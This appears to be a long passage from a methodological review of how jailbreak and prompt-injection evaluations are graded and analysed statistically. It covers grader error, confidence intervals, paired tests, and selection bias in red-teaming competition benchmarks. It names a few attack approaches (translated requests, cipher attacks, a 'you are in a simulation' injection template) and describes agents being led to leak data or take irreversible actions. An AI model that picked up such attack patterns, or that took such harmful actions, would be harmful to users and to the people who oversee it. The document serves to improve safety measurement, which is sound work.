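Beyer and colleagues propose checking about 100 responses by hand. This takes a few hours, and it would have exposed the translated requests that keyword matching counted as successes. But 100 responses are too few to show that a grader is accurate enough for attacks with many attempts. If a person reads 100 harmless responses and the grader got every one right, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Over 100 attempts, a grader with that rate would wrongly count 95% of base prompts as broken. For those attacks, someone needs to read every flagged response that decides a result, as the Best-of-N researchers did.

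The choice of responses to check matters as much as the number. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) sampled 300 responses from the conditions its claims depended on, taking more from conditions where the measured difference was small. The human raters did not know the model, the condition or the grader's verdict. Llama Guard 3 agreed with the raters on 94.8% of the 97 responses with stored verdicts. It wrongly counted five responses as harmful and missed no harmful ones.

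The grader overcounts successes, and the paper concludes that the reported results for defences are therefore conservative. Overcounting alone doesn't show this, because a defence's benefit is the difference between two attack success rates, and false positives that fell mainly on the undefended model would exaggerate it. The paper has better evidence for one unusual model, Falcon-Mamba. Human raters found that the defence lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, if anything a larger drop than the grader had measured.

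Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing grader performance separately for each target model and each attack. The research group FAR.AI reported it by model and by type of harm in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its red team labelled 600 responses from four models and compared the labels with the verdicts of an automated grader built on GPT-5.4-mini. The overall false positive rate was 2.3%, and the grader missed 23.6% of the harmful responses. The missed share was similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%) but ranged from 11% for cyber attacks to 33% for biology. This variation alone could distort a comparison between two models tested on different mixes of harm.

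The share of true successes that the grader missed could not be calculated for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the final labels contained no true successes from either model. This will often happen with the safest models. The first round of labels had included five successes from GPT-5.5, all of which the grader had missed, but a second reader who saw neither the first label nor the grader's verdict rejected all five. Without that second reading, these few human errors would have put the grader's miss rate on GPT-5.5 at 100%. FAR.AI reread only the 84 responses on which the grader and the first label disagreed. This could raise agreement between the grader and the human labels, which went from 86% to 89%, but could not find mistakes that the grader and the first reader had both made.

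The published miss rate also depends on how FAR.AI chose the sample. For Gemini and Grok, it selected roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, and people found that 58 of the 206 unflagged ones were harmful. If the grader flagged only a fifth of the responses in a full run, the miss rate would be about 54% instead of 24%. Anyone who samples by the grader's verdict needs to weight the results by how often each verdict occurs in the full run before using them in the correction.

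*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends continuing an attack until it has several flagged responses per base prompt. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a prompt with one flagged response has a 22% chance of having produced a truly harmful response, and a prompt with five has about a 71% chance of having produced at least one. The benefit is smaller if the grader keeps making the same mistake, such as flagging every response that repeats the request. Requiring several flagged responses before counting a success would also change what the success rate measures, so an evaluator would have to apply the same rule to every attack.

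Adding more graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In the Munich data, the four graders agreed almost unanimously on some prompts and were still consistently wrong. In one case, a grader's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three had all misjudged, whereas independent errors would have left it unchanged. Disagreement among graders is still useful for choosing which responses people should read, as long as they also read a sample of the responses with unanimous verdicts.

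## How much fifty or 150 prompts can show

Even with a perfect grader, an attack success rate depends partly on which prompts the evaluator happened to test and which responses the model happened to give. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) introduced a method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. OpenAI described o1, a model trained this way, as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. In the same paper, human grading removed most of the gap between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

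Beyer and colleagues checked whether the paper's two public test sets were large enough to support the claim against Claude. The sets were StrongREJECT, which has 313 harmful prompts that a model should refuse, and XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. The researchers estimated the counts by measuring the published chart.

| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
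|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated grader | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human graders | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were in fact equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Beyer and colleagues used a z-test, which divides the difference by its standard error:

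$$z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}.$$

Here $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the two rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of prompts, and $\hat p$ is the rate over both groups combined. A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

With the automated grader, o1's advantage in refusing harmful requests was clearly significant, but its advantage on harmless requests was not, and a Pareto improvement needs both. With human graders, neither advantage was significant. The models may still differ, since the XSTest data fit anything from a 1-point advantage for Claude to a 9-point advantage for o1.

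### Intervals for a single rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes on 150 prompts give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two teams each drew 150 prompts from the same population and tested the same attack on the same model, their rates would differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in twelve.

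The interval in most textbooks relies on the normal distribution and is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. The Wilson interval instead collects every true rate that a z-test would not reject given $s$ successes on $n$ prompts:

$$\frac{s+\tfrac12 z^2\pm z\sqrt{\tfrac{s(n-s)}{n}+\tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval does the same with exact binomial probabilities in place of the normal approximation.

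| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 of 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 20 of 50 | 26.4% to 53.6% | 27.6% to 53.8% | 26.4% to 54.8% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |

The three methods nearly agree in the middle of the scale. Near zero, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and with no successes it has no width. Averaged over the whole scale, it also misses the true rate too often. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

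They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. But the Wilson interval is approximate, and it can miss the true rate too often when that rate is very low. Suppose the true rate is 0.35% and an evaluator tests 50 prompts. The chance of at least one success is 16%, and even one success puts the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval just above 0.35%, so the interval misses the true rate 16% of the time instead of 5%. Clopper-Pearson never misses more than 5% of the time, so it is safer when someone wants a guaranteed limit on the rate of a rare failure.

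With no successes in $n$ prompts, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or roughly $3.7/n$. It is 7.1% for 50 prompts and 2.4% for 150. The limit first falls below 1% at 368 prompts.

Zeros like these are common in current papers. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models on five kinds of attack with 50 prompts each. Direct requests never succeeded against four of the models, but the true success rate for any of the four could be 7%. Niloy and Rahaman calculated intervals for the overall rates with Student's t-distribution, which would give these four results intervals of zero width.

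### From 20 successes to 30

Suppose an attack breaks 20 of 50 prompts before a revision and 30 of 50 afterwards. The z-test gives $z=2.0$ and a p-value of 0.046. Many statistics programs apply a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that successes come in whole numbers and raises the p-value to 0.07. An author could therefore call the improvement significant or not depending on a software default. The 95% interval for the difference is more informative, running from about 1 to 39 percentage points, so the revision may have barely changed the success rate or doubled it.

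Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, though readers often compare two results by checking for overlap. The Wilson intervals here, 28% to 54% before the revision and 46% to 72% after it, overlap even though the uncorrected test is significant. Each rate has a standard error of 6.9 points, so two normal intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than $1.96\times(6.9+6.9)$, or 27 points. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{6.9^2+6.9^2}=9.8$ points, and a difference of about 19 points is enough for its interval to exclude zero.

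Error bars can also make a difference look more certain than it is. The bars in OpenAI's chart show one standard deviation, so they are about half as wide as 95% intervals. By the usual formula, the XSTest bars would run from 91.2% to 94.4% for o1 and from 86.8% to 90.8% for Claude. These ranges don't overlap, but the difference between the two scores is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.12).

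### Pairing the results prompt by prompt

So far, the calculations have treated the two sets of results as if they came from unrelated prompts. If the evaluator ran both versions of the attack on the same 50 prompts, a paired comparison uses more of the information. Prompts with the same result both times say nothing about which version is stronger. If the revision made no difference, each of the others would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how surprising the observed split would be. If $b$ prompts changed one way and $c$ the other,

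$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c},$$

with a maximum of 1. The same totals of 20 and 30 can lead to quite different answers.

| | Few prompts changed | Many prompts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Broken both times | 18 | 10 |
| Broken only after the revision | 12 | 20 |
| Broken only before the revision | 2 | 10 |
| Never broken | 18 | 10 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.013 | 0.10 |
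| 95% interval for the difference | 6 to 34 points | −1 to 41 points |

In the first column, the revised attack kept nearly all its earlier successes and added 12, which is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. In the second, the results for 30 prompts changed. With these totals, about 26 would change if the old and new results were unrelated, so the old result for a prompt did not help to predict the new one.

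Pairing results by prompt usually helps, because some prompts are harder than others for any attack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that model comparisons report the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations between scores.

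A paired test could also change the verdict on o1. Beyer and colleagues had only totals, so they used unpaired tests although both models had answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 failed 18 prompts and Claude failed 28. If Claude failed all 18 of the prompts that o1 failed, the models differed on only ten prompts, all in o1's favour, and the paired p-value is 0.002. If the models had no failures in common, it is 0.18. The published totals are consistent with both cases, so distinguishing between them requires the results for each prompt.

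### Ten runs of one prompt

An evaluator might try to enlarge a small test by running each of 50 prompts ten times and reporting 500 results. But if a model nearly always refuses a certain prompt, the tenth refusal adds almost nothing to the first nine. The results are clustered by prompt. With $m$ runs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same prompt, $N$ results are worth about

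$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, the 500 results are worth about 91. At a success rate of 40%, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of 4 points, when the correct figure is 10.

The extra runs still help a little. One run per prompt would have given a margin of error of 14 points, but 500 different prompts would have reduced it to 4. More runs are most useful when the claim is only about these 50 prompts, because the choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty.

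The clustered standard error estimates the correlation from the data. It adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clust}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{it}-\bar y)(y_{jt}-\bar y)},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the result of run $i$ on prompt $t$ (1 for a success and 0 for a failure) and $\bar y$ is the overall rate. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, it can be more than three times the ordinary standard error. Bowyer and colleagues warn that intervals based on it are still unreliable when the dataset is small.

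Another method is to resample whole clusters. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each one, recalculates the rate and repeats this thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with questions that each appear in several paraphrases. Near-duplicate prompts, such as AdvBench's 24 about bombs, also need to be resampled together as a cluster.

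Clustering and pairing can occur in the same test. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026), which studies how to detect images that blend two people's faces, tested three image pairs from each of 40 people. In one comparison, 15 pairs changed result, all in the same direction, so the exact McNemar p-value is 0.00006. Those pairs came from 13 people, and counting each person once raises the p-value to 0.0002. The conclusion holds, but treating the pairs as independent overstated the evidence. The paper bases its main analysis on resampling people and treats the McNemar tests as supplementary.

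### Variation between seeds and gradings

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much an attack success rate changes when someone repeats the attack or the grading. They ran four attacks on five open models with five random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. For most combinations, the highest and lowest success rates across seeds were at most 20 percentage points apart. For Best-of-N graded by the larger of two Llama Guard models, they were up to 50 points apart.

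Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one also had a large effect, lowering the rates by 12 to 24 points. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. An example in the paper helps explain such drops. In it, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful, and the grader has a 50% chance of calling each of the other three harmful. A single grading gives a success rate between 70% and 100%, with an average of 85%. Under the ten-verdict rule, each borderline response counts as harmful only once in 1,024 times, so the rate is almost always 70%.

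The two rules measure different things, so it is not quite accurate to describe the single-verdict rate as biased upwards, as Monteuuis and colleagues do. That rate, 85%, correctly estimates how often the grader returns a harmful verdict, while the 70% is the share of responses that it always calls harmful. Neither number shows whether the grader is right. Setting the grader's temperature to zero removes the difference between the rules, but any mistakes then recur every time it grades the same response.

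Setting a model's temperature to zero does not always make its answers repeatable. In a separate check, Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

The paper gives two different numbers of prompts for its main experiments and doesn't explain the difference. The main text mentions a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", in which each prompt accounts for ten percentage points. The appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 results. Ten is more plausible, because the paper describes the prompts as a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. Almost all the rates and differences in the text are also even numbers, as they would be if ten prompts and five seeds gave 50 results, each accounting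 for two percentage points.

The uncertainty depends heavily on how many of the results are independent. For PAIR's 80%, the Wilson interval is 79% to 81% with 5,000 independent results and 67% to 89% with 50. If all five seeds always gave the same result for a prompt, there would be only ten independent results, and the interval would be 49% to 94%. The drop from stricter grading is better supported than the rates, because it appeared in all eleven combinations of attack, model and grader. The ranking of the attacks also held throughout, with PAIR first, TAP second and Best-of-N third, but ten prompts are little evidence that it would hold for other requests.

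### Many comparisons and the best of several

A paper that tests several attacks on several models makes many comparisons, and some are likely to look significant by chance. If 30 independent comparisons involve no real differences, there is a 79% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0017 for 30 comparisons.

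Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested 30 combinations of five defences and six models on the same 100 jailbreak prompts. They highlight SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. With SmoothLLM, the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. They call the increase significant (p ≈ 0.03) and conclude that the defence itself made the model less safe.

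This was the largest increase among the 30 combinations, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. The p-value of 0.03 is far above the Bonferroni threshold. They also used an unpaired test. A paired test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.10, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction. They have released their records, so other researchers can calculate it.

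Two other results in the same study have stronger support. A defence that hides some of the words and has the model fill them in lowered the attack success rate on IBM's Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%, with a p-value of about 0.00006. Under another defence, Erase-and-Check, the rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%. No attack had succeeded without the defence, so every changed outcome was a new success. If both rates come from the same 100 prompts, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.001, which passes the corrected threshold. The 11-point rise is therefore better evidence that a defence can backfire than the 14-point rise on Phi-4.

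Most findings can survive correction. Niloy and Rahaman compared all 21 pairs of their seven models and found 14 significant differences without a correction, where chance alone would produce about one if the models were equally vulnerable. Applying z-tests to their published rates gives the same 14, and nine of them remain significant after the Bonferroni correction. Those nine include all six comparisons involving Mistral-7B, the most vulnerable model at 62%. The difference between Gemma 2 9B (26.0%) and Llama 3.1 8B (18.4%) is one of the five that lose significance.

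Reporting only the best of several results tends to overstate an attack's success rate. Suppose nine versions of an attack all have a true success rate of 40%, and each is tested on its own set of 100 prompts. The measured rates will vary by several points by chance, and the best will average about 47%. With 36 versions, it will average about 50%. Using the same prompts for every version usually reduces this inflation, because hard prompts lower all the rates together. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the version on one set of prompts and measuring its rate on another. Keeping only the attacks that succeeded against an earlier model creates a similar bias.

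The largest gap that Maple and colleagues found was on Mistral-7B, where their best bijection configuration reached 81% against a mean of 16%. With 100 prompts, chance would add only about eight points to the best of 36 configurations, so most of the gap comes from real differences between them. The best configuration, however, left all 26 letters unchanged. The cipher that defines the attack therefore had no effect, and the 81% is the rate for plain requests preceded by examples. An author who reported only that figure would have wrongly attributed it to the cipher.

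### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues accept that small samples are still enough when effects are large. The table below gives the smallest difference that an unpaired test has at least an 80% chance of finding significant at the 5% level, for rates near 50%.

| Prompts per condition | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 150 | 16 points |
| 300 | 11 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points |

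Pairing the results by prompt can reduce the smallest detectable difference. If only a fifth of 150 prompts change result between the two conditions, it falls from 16 points to about 10.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect large enough to detect in a very small test. PACE is a defence that checks each action of an AI agent, such as sending an email, before the agent carries it out. An automated search with up to 50 attempts per case made an undefended agent take unauthorised actions in 21 of 30 cases, but succeeded in none against the defended agent. All 21 changes favoured the defence, so the exact McNemar p-value is about one in a million. Thirty cases are plenty to show that the defence stopped this search much of the time, but too few to show that it nearly always works, because the paper's 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate against the defended agent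 runs from 0% to 11.4%.

Niloy and Rahaman tested defences on 20 prompts. Adding a reminder to refuse harmful requests cut successful attacks on Mistral-7B from ten to two. They report only totals, but the exact McNemar p-value must lie between 0.008 and 0.04, whatever the results for individual prompts. That is reasonable evidence for one planned comparison, but weaker for the best of eight combinations of defence and model, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.006. Paraphrasing the prompts raised successful attacks on the same model from ten to twelve. The p-value for that change is at least 0.5, and Niloy and Rahaman say the change is too small to support a strong claim.

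## Attack collections built from what beat earlier models

A comparison is unfair if the testers chose the attacks because they had already beaten one of the models. Testing more prompts and pairing the results makes the comparison more precise but does not fix this problem. Many static attack sets begin as the successful attacks from a red-teaming contest, which testers then replay on later models. The models attacked in the contest are source models, and models added afterwards are unseen models. An unseen model can get a much lower attack success rate than a source model even when both are equally easy to attack.

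### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

Gray Swan, an AI security company, built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) from a public competition it held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios, each with one forbidden behaviour, such as showing a user another patient's medical records.

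During the competition, a program checked for the forbidden action, three language models voted on whether the attack had succeeded, or both. These graders sometimes passed attacks they should have failed. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to avoid French, and a participant won by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Zou and colleagues therefore used a stricter language-model grader to recheck the successful submissions for the benchmark. They then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of behaviour and model, which gave 4,700 attacks. The maximum for 22 models and 44 behaviours is 4,840, so almost every combination had the full five.

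Zou and colleagues ran the collection on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten attacks most models came close to 100%. The results support their conclusion that the attacks generalise well to unseen models. They are weaker evidence of how unseen models compare with source models, because each source model faced about five attacks per behaviour that had already worked on it, while unseen models faced no such attacks.

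Zou and colleagues also broke the results down by the source of each attack. Attacks succeeded most often against the model they were found on. Those found on robust models transferred best to other models. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

The replay also used a different grader from the competition, o4-mini, which scored its own responses as well as those of other models. Many attacks were conversations of several turns, and the replay kept everything before the agent's last reply, so an unseen model had to continue a conversation in which another model had written the earlier replies. This could make an attack easier or harder, and the published rates do not separate this effect from the effect of selection.

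### Two models that are equally easy to attack

Suppose people write 1,000 attacks and try each one once on model A. Each of a random 200 works on A half the time, and the other 800 never work. The same is true of model B, but with a separate random 200. Over all 1,000 attacks, the success rate is 10% on both models.

About 100 attacks succeed on A, and the testers keep those. Each works only half the time, so about 50 succeed when the testers replay them on A. Only about 20 of the 100 can work on B at all, and those also work half the time, so about 10 succeed. A therefore looks five times as vulnerable as B.

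A also appears to have improved. Every attack in the collection beat A when the testers found it, but only half beat A on replay. This is regression to the mean, because the attacks first succeeded partly by luck, which does not carry over to the replay. A developer could release an exact copy of A under a new name and report that half of the attacks that had beaten the old model no longer worked. A bridging run on the old model would expose this false improvement, but it would not remove the gap between A and B.

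Real models share some weaknesses, which shrinks the gap. In the table, both models still have a true rate of 10% over all 1,000 attacks.

| Share of A's 200 working attacks that can also work on B | A on replay | B on replay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (chance) | 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

In general, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that an attack works on A and on B, and let both average $\mu$ over all the attacks anyone wrote. An attack enters the collection with probability $p$, so attacks that work well on A are over-represented. The expected replay rates are

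$$\text{A: }\frac{E[p^2]}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu},\qquad \text{B: }\frac{E[pq]}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{\mu}.$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so selection adds 40 percentage points to A's rate. It adds the same to B's if the same attacks work on both models, and nothing if success on one is unrelated to success on the other. A successor to A probably shares more of A's weaknesses than another company's model does, so the bias should usually favour the competitor more than the successor.

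Collecting attacks from many models dilutes the bias. If 22 source models with unrelated weaknesses each supplied the same number of attacks, a source model in this example would score about 12% and an unseen one 10%. But dilution reduces the bias much more in a one-attempt rate than in an at-least-once rate. Suppose a collection has 110 attacks on one behaviour. Five came from a very robust model and each works on it half the time, while the other 105 never work on it. A randomly chosen attack succeeds against that model about 2% of the time, but a tester who tries all 110 will succeed at least once 97% of the time. An equally robust unseen model, whose weak points nobody has looked for yet, would score zero on both measures.

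### An earlier warning from language tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this problem in ordinary tests of language understanding. Models had begun to score so highly that researchers made the tests harder by removing questions that an existing model, called the adversary, could easily answer. Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong is the same kind of selection as keeping the attacks that beat it.

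Phang and colleagues applied one such filter, AFLite, to four tests, using 18 models as adversaries. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%.

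The ranking of the models, however, depended on which adversary had done the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the models they scored separately from the copies they used for filtering, so the penalty extended to models closely related to the adversary. They also suggest that the rankings may be unstable because hard filtering narrows the range of scores, which lets chance easily reorder the models. That could explain the general instability, but not why models tended to fall when the filter used the same pretrained model.

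Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written to fool a particular model, which is closer to a red-teaming competition. In two rounds of one such test, ANLI, most models scored about as well as guessing. RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers were trying to fool, scored markedly worse than guessing. Difficulty alone would have lowered its score only to the level of guessing, so the more likely cause is that the questions were selected because they fooled it. Phang and colleagues drew only tentative conclusions from this part because so few adversaries were available.

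### Replays from a second competition

Results from a later Gray Swan competition on indirect prompt injection can be used to estimate how much selection matters in practice. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, which gave 2,679 attacks, and replayed each one once on the 13 source models and two unseen ones. Four of the models could not process images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that did not need images. The rates below are shares of attacks, not of harmful requests.

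Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% worked again, a rate that Dziemian and colleagues describe as on par with less robust models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They acknowledge that a single run per attack may be unreliable and would prefer several. Some failures may also have come from the language models that simulated tools and graded answers, which can vary between runs.

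The source models contributed very unequal numbers of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344, while Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, supplied only 44. Across the full collection, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, or about 67. At least 22 of those must have come from its own 44, and without that set the rate would have been at most 1.7%. Those 44 attacks, fewer than 2% of the collection, therefore accounted for about a third of its measured failures. An equally robust model that had not been used to source attacks would have looked clearly better.

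Selection matters much less for the comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an attack success rate of 45%, and the unseen Gemini 3 Pro, at 16%. Even if all 344 attacks credited to Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked again, removing them would leave its rate at about 37%. The bias may be larger than the source labels suggest, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model and use it on another, and Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only within the same model and behaviour. Some attacks credited to other models may have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro first. But the gap is large enough that Gemini 3 Pro probably resisted these attacks better.

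In another comparison, the bias works against the reported finding. Kimi K2 with thinking on was a source model and had an attack success rate of 30%. With thinking off, it was not a source model and had a rate of 35%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that thinking may have made the model more robust. Since the collection included 211 attacks that had already beaten the thinking version, the true difference may be somewhat larger than five percentage points.

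The mix of sources also determines how hard the collection is. The 44 attacks collected against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A different balance of sources could give Opus 4.5 an attack success rate near zero or several times 2.5%, even if the model, scenarios and grader stayed the same.

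### The 28-scenario benchmark in the Opus 5 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a newer Gray Swan collection. Anthropic had retired ART because its recent models scored almost perfectly, which made them hard to tell apart. The ART results in its cards also came from a narrower selection than the 4,700 attacks. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, and that the test covered 19 scenarios. Two ART scores can therefore be based on different attacks.

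For the new benchmark, Gray Swan, Anthropic, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers organised another competition. It had 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools, in which the attacker tried to cause irreversible harm such as deleting data or leaking private files. After removing duplicates, Anthropic and its partners selected 1,130 attacks (about 40 per scenario) "that showed high transferability across target models". The card gives the probability of at least one success in 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

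The benchmark's description does not define high transferability or list the models on which the organisers measured it. The charts identify some of the source models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the other models because it was in the competition. In the June card, Anthropic gives the same warning about its own Claude Sonnet 4.6 and adds that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were not in the competition, so their results are "directly comparable evaluations of attack transfer".

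These warnings cover only models that people attacked in the competition. When organisers choose attacks for transferability, they select again for attacks that work on the models they used to measure it. A model used only for that measurement would have much the same disadvantage as a source model.

Selecting for transferability also has a benefit, because it favours attacks that exploit common weaknesses. In a variant of the invented example, 5% of the attacks exploit a weakness that every model shares, and each model also has random weak points of its own, so that 20% of the attacks can succeed against it. Each of those attacks works half the time. If the testers keep the attacks that succeeded on A, the unseen model B scores 18%. If they keep only attacks that succeeded on both A and a third model, C, B scores 36%, while A and C remain at 50%. The gap between source and unseen models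 shrinks from 32 points to 14, though B is still as vulnerable as the others.

### The case for filtered collections

Only 3% of the attempts in the second competition succeeded, so a random, unfiltered sample would rarely beat a robust model, and two such models would be hard to tell apart. A filtered set stays hard for longer and costs little to run. Zou and colleagues put the cost of their transfer experiments at roughly $1,000. Phang and colleagues also accept that filtering produces harder tests, and they consider it workable if researchers choose carefully which models to compare.

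Replaying known attacks also resembles what many real attackers do. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that told the agent it was inside a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Anyone who obtained that template could have tried it on a new model the day the model came out.

For a company about to replace model A with model B, the biased result may even be the useful one. In the original invented example, the success rate of known attacks really would fall from 50% to 10% after the switch. The company would be wrong only if it took this as evidence that B is harder to attack in general. Its advantage would last until attackers began to search for B's own weaknesses.

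### Separating source models from unseen ones

Most remedies require a record of where each attack came from. At a minimum, a benchmark should give the source model of every attack. A fuller record would list every model on which someone had tried the attack, with the results, because an attack credited to one model may have been developed on another. Dziemian and colleagues published the number of attacks from each source and the success rate for each pair of source and target. Readers can use these figures to estimate how much Opus 4.5's own attacks added to its rate.

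The simplest use of the record is to report source and unseen models in separate groups, without ranking them together. This takes no extra work, but it often rules out the comparison readers want most, between a new model and the predecessor that people attacked in the competition.

Scoring each model only on attacks found on other models allows that comparison. In the invented example, A and B would both show their true rate of 10% on attacks found on an unrelated third model. With real data, this method can favour the most robust model, because the attacks found on it tend to be the strongest. Opus 4.5 would not be tested on the 44 attacks found on it, but every other model would be. A fairer way to compare two models is to remove the attacks found on either one and test both on the rest. The results of Phang and colleagues suggest also removing attacks found on close relatives, at least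 as a check.

An evaluator can also select attacks on one half of the data and test on the other, but the result depends on what is split. Suppose the testers run every attack several times on A, choose attacks using half of the runs, and measure the success rate on the other half. The measured rate for A would correctly be 50% instead of 100%. The rate for B would still be 10%, because the testers chose the attacks by their results on A. To remove that gap, they have to split the models, choosing transferable attacks by their results on one half and reporting results only for the other. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of adversaries, which would spread the disadvantage over more models but require more resources.

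None of these methods searches for the new model's own weaknesses, which requires people to attack it directly. Anthropic and Gray Swan did this for Sonnet 5 in a one-week contest with 11 new scenarios. Expert red-teamers attacked old and new models without knowing which was which, and each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. The success rate counted all valid attempts, so the attacks were not chosen for having beaten an earlier model. Such a contest can depend heavily on a few participants. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

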